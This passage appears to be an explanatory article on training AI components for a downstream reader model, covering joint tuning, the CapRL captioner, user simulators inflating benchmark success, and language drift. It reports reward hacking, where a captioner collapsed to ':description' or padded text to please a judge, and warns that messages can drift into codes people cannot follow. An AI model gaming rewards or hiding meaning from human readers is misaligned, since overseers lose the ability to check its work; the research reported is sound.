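Three pictures placed in random order would be in the correct order 17% of the time, so the untrained system did little better than chance, even though Llama-3-8B had already been through ordinary tuning. Training the language model alone gained 33 points, compared with 41 from training both. Choosing the best of four sets did about as well on order, but it requires four times as many pictures per request and a way to score them.

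The improvement over the untrained system may be partly an artefact, because the paper attributes the 32% to a system with Stable Diffusion XL, a different image generator from the one that was trained. This problem does not affect the comparison between the three trained versions.

### Joint against separate tuning

A second experiment compares joint tuning with the more common practice of tuning each component separately. The system consists of two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model. The first drafts an answer, and the second is given the question and the draft and writes the final answer.

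The preference data contained only questions and final answers, not drafts. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled two drafts y at each training step and approximated the probability of a final answer z as

p(z|x) ≈ Σ p₁(y|x) · p₂(z|x, y),

with the sum over the sampled drafts. Training then makes a draft more likely if it leads to the better final answer. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on 193 questions.

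| System | Wins against the dataset's preferred answers | Wins against the untrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.8% | – |
| Each model tuned separately | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| Only the first trained on final answers | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Only the second trained on final answers | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| Both trained on final answers | 19.8% | 66.4% |

With so few questions, the standard errors are around three points. Joint tuning's lead over separate tuning in the first column could be chance, but its nine-point lead in the second is more convincing. Training only the second model on the system's results also did slightly better than tuning both separately.

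The second component mattered more here, while the first mattered more in the image system. This is probably because the second language model receives the original question and can ignore a poor draft. The image generator receives only the prompt, so it can't recover what the prompt leaves out.

### A captioner for a reader that cannot see

A captioner describes images in words. In *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the reader is a language model that receives only the caption, and the captioner earns a reward when the reader can answer questions about the image:

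1. A large model that accepts images writes multiple-choice questions about each training image.
2. A smaller one answers every question with and without the image. The researchers keep only questions that it gets right with the image and wrong without it, so that general knowledge is not enough.
3. The captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, writes several captions for the image.
4. The reader answers questions from each caption. Its share of correct answers is the caption's reward. The options appear in a new order each time, so a reader that favours the first option doesn't distort the reward.
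5. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes captions with above-average rewards more likely.

A caption that lists each region's sales gets a higher reward than "A bar chart of sales by region" because a reader that can't see the chart would have to guess from the second caption which region sold most. The second caption may still be good for a person who can see the chart.

For comparison, Xing and colleagues trained the same captioner on scores from two judges, UnifiedReward (a general reward model for images and text) and an untuned copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table shows how well a text-only reader then answered questions from the captions, on average over eleven tests and on one test about infographics.

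| Captioner | Average | Infographics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9% | 40.2% |
| Trained on UnifiedReward's scores | 38.4% | 33.6% |
| Trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores | 42.5% | 49.3% |
| Trained on the reader's answers | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3% | 60.8% |

Training the small captioner on the reader model's answers made it perform as well as one 24 times its size. UnifiedReward, one of two judges, was biased towards short captions, and the captioner eventually wrote only ":description". The other judge was biased towards long captions, and the captioner padded its text with material unrelated to the image.

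This experiment is the closest available comparison with captions tuned for human approval, but it is a loose one. Neither judge's scores are human ratings of captions, and no person would approve of ":description". The experiment shows that a learned judge of captions is easy to exploit, but it doesn't test whether the captions people prefer are bad for a reader. That test would require tuning one captioner on human ratings and another on the reader's answers, with the same images.

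The comparison also favours CapRL slightly, because the model that read the captions in the test was a further-trained version of the one used in training. A separate experiment suggests that the captions are useful more widely. Xing and colleagues rewrote the captions of two existing datasets, left the images unchanged, and trained new image-and-text models on them. The new captions raised average scores from 56.7% to 58.7% on one dataset and from 57.1% to 59.9% on the other.

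The reward depends only on details the questions cover, so a caption isn't penalized for a false detail that no question covers.

### Assistants that play the user

Developers often test a chatbot in conversation with another tuned assistant, which plays the user from a prompt describing that user and a goal. The chatbot's input then comes from a model tuned to write clear, complete and helpful messages, but real users often don't write that way.

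In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft measured the difference. They also trained their own simulator, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The simulator learned to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and a one-line summary of the user's goal.

| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
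|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Human authorship, according to a detector of AI text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the role of the user | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests another | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In a test of whether a simulator stays in its role, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for help. GPT-4o, simulating the user, usually dropped the role of asker and tried to answer the question.

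A base model was also a better starting point for UserLM-8b than a tuned one. On a second collection of real conversations, the simulator's perplexity was 27.25 when training started from the tuned version of Llama-3-8B and no more than 14.92 when it started from the base version. This is close to a before-and-after test of whether tuning makes a model worse at a downstream role. But the tuned version had also been trained on example answers, so preference tuning may explain only part of the difference.

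### How much simulated users inflate success

Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as the assistant on a set of maths and programming tasks, scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. No real users did the same tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the lower score is more realistic. UserLM-8b revealed somewhat less of the necessary information and often added its own demands, such as a name for the function. Either could make a task harder than a real user would.

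Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, supplied the missing human baseline. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in τ-bench, in which an assistant helps customers of an airline or a shop and has to change the right records in a database. With the same tasks and assistant, the success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

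The simulated customers were easier to serve than human ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, so the assistant had less to find out.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports more inflation with newer models. When three leading assistants played the customer, the tested assistant's success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4%, again compared with 63.6% when people did. The tested assistant was GPT-5.5, but the human figure matches the one from Zhou and colleagues, who tested the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human trials, some of the gap comes from the stronger assistant.

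An average can also hide errors in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o served simulated customers and people from four countries on 18 shop tasks. With American participants, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of this is expected, because tasks chosen for extreme results in five runs would score closer to the average in any new test.

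Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, and blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of those with people. A developer who relied on simulation would spend too much effort on the assistant's execution and too little on misunderstandings with customers. Simulated success rates were also less accurate for some groups. They were off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

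Simulators trained on real user turns can still have these problems. In Zhou and colleagues' study, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100 for likeness to people, below most of the prompted assistants in the comparison, the best of which scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other. UserLM-8b sometimes even introduced itself as the customer service agent. The assistant did worse with all four specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which trained simulators often imitate people better but are harder to adapt to new kinds of user or assistant.

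The specialised simulators in Phan and colleagues' comparison came closer, with success rates within 10.3 points of the human rate. The team trained its own simulator on real conversations, users' reports of what they were thinking, and 13 difficult habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through.

### Training an assistant against a simulated user

A poor simulator does more damage in training, because the assistant adapts to it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a tuned model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after training on real user turns from WildChat.

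Then 283 people tried pairs of assistants on writing tasks and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people showed almost no preference for it. The assistant trained with the simulator built from real turns won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the other trained assistant.

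The next table shows the scores that AI judges gave each assistant, out of 100, when it talked to different simulators.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the simulator built from real turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Simulator built from real turns | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Simulator built from other real turns | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

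The top row alone shows a gain of 20 points and gives no reason to prefer either simulator. The lower rows show the weakness that the human study confirmed. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore a way to detect such weaknesses early with few resources.

Prompting the role-playing model with varied personalities and real opening messages helped but did not close the gap. A larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, while a larger simulator trained on real turns produced a better assistant. On maths and programming, assistants trained with the basic role-playing model did not differ significantly from those trained with the simulator, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

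Phan and colleagues found a similar benefit on eight sets of tasks. Assistants trained with their simulator averaged 29.5 points across nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The test included no people, so it shows that the gain carries over to other simulators but not that human users would notice it.

### Dependence on one reader

A component trained for one reader may not suit any other. If the shop in the opening example switched to lists and the field reader, and later had to return to a conversational reader, its success rate would fall from 90% to 60%. That is worse than the 70% it started with, and the shop would have to retrain the writer to recover.

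The risk is greatest when both components train together. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) objects that messages several agents learn jointly are hard to use in a team of different, existing models. CapRL trained only the captioner and used an ordinary language model as the reader, which may be why its captions were also useful to other models.

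An engineer can reduce a component's dependence on a particular reader model by drawing the reader at random from several models during training. Another model is held back for testing. If the score rises with the training readers but not with the held-back model, the component has learned the training readers' quirks. This takes more computing time than training with a single reader, but probably less than retraining every time the reader is replaced.

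### Text that people can no longer follow

A reward based only on the reader's performance does not train the writer to remain understandable to people. If "rfnd 40 dmg" leads to the same refund as "Please refund £40 because the item arrived damaged", the two notes earn the same reward, and a penalty on length would favour the first. After many such changes, an employee investigating a wrong refund may be unable to tell what the note meant.

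*Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes how language models gradually lose normal grammar and meaning when training rewards only success at a task, which researchers call *language drift*. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which reviews research on agents that learn to communicate, reports that messages can drift away from human language even when the agents start with it. It adds that sender and receiver adapt to each other during training, so a short, apparently meaningless token could come to carry a detailed message.

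This evidence comes mostly from agents that trained together for a task. The SysDPO and CapRL papers report no such drift, and the CapRL paper describes its captions as better organised after training. Both methods keep the generator close to a reference model, and in CapRL the model that reads the captions never adapts to the captioner. Drift is therefore a risk worth checking for, but it isn't inevitable.

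The simplest remedy is another term in the reward. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extend the method to video and add two terms to the reader's accuracy. One rewards timestamps that are valid and in order. The other gives full marks to captions of up to 2,048 tokens and none to those above 3,072. A readability term could work in the same way:

reward = share of questions answered correctly + γ · readability.

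Suppose a caption full of abbreviations lets the reader answer 90% of questions and has a readability of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a plain caption lets it answer 86% and has a readability of 0.9. The plain caption scores higher if 0.6γ is greater than 0.04, or γ is above about 0.07. The engineer then gives up four points of accuracy for text that people can check. Some loss of this kind is likely, since student models learned best from the reasoning traces that people found hardest to follow.

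*Multi-Agent Language Models* also suggests penalizing divergence from the original model, freezing some layers, or training only a small set of added weights. These measures limit how much the writer can change, including in useful ways.

The generator can reward-hack a readability score, and fluent text can still contain something people don't notice, like the image Thrush and colleagues hid in theirs. A better test is to give people a sample of the messages and ask them the questions the reader model has to answer. If the reader model gets 90% right and people get only 50%, the messages probably rely on a code that people don't know.

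### Which component to retrain

An engineer can find the weak component in a two-model system before training anything:

1. Run the system on a few hundred real tasks, record the share that succeed, and save every message between the models. If people will use the system, at least some of the tests should involve real users.
2. Replace the writer's messages with careful ones written by a person, and run the reader again. If success rises from 60% to 85%, better messages could bring up to 25 points.
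3. Give the original messages to a stronger reader, or to a person. If success rises only to 65%, the messages lack information that no reader could supply, and the writer should be retrained first. If it rises to 85%, the information is there and the reader is failing to use it.
4. Have the writer produce four messages per task and count how often at least one leads to success. If that share is high, selecting among the messages may be enough, provided the system has a way to score the results.
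5. If neither replacement helps alone, try both together. A gain that appears only then is the situation in the refund table and calls for joint training.
6. Otherwise, train the weaker component on the system's final result and keep the other one fixed. If one of the models is closed, only the open one can adapt, whichever is weaker.
7. Test the new version with a reader that took no part in training, and have people answer questions from its messages. Repeat both tests whenever either component changes.
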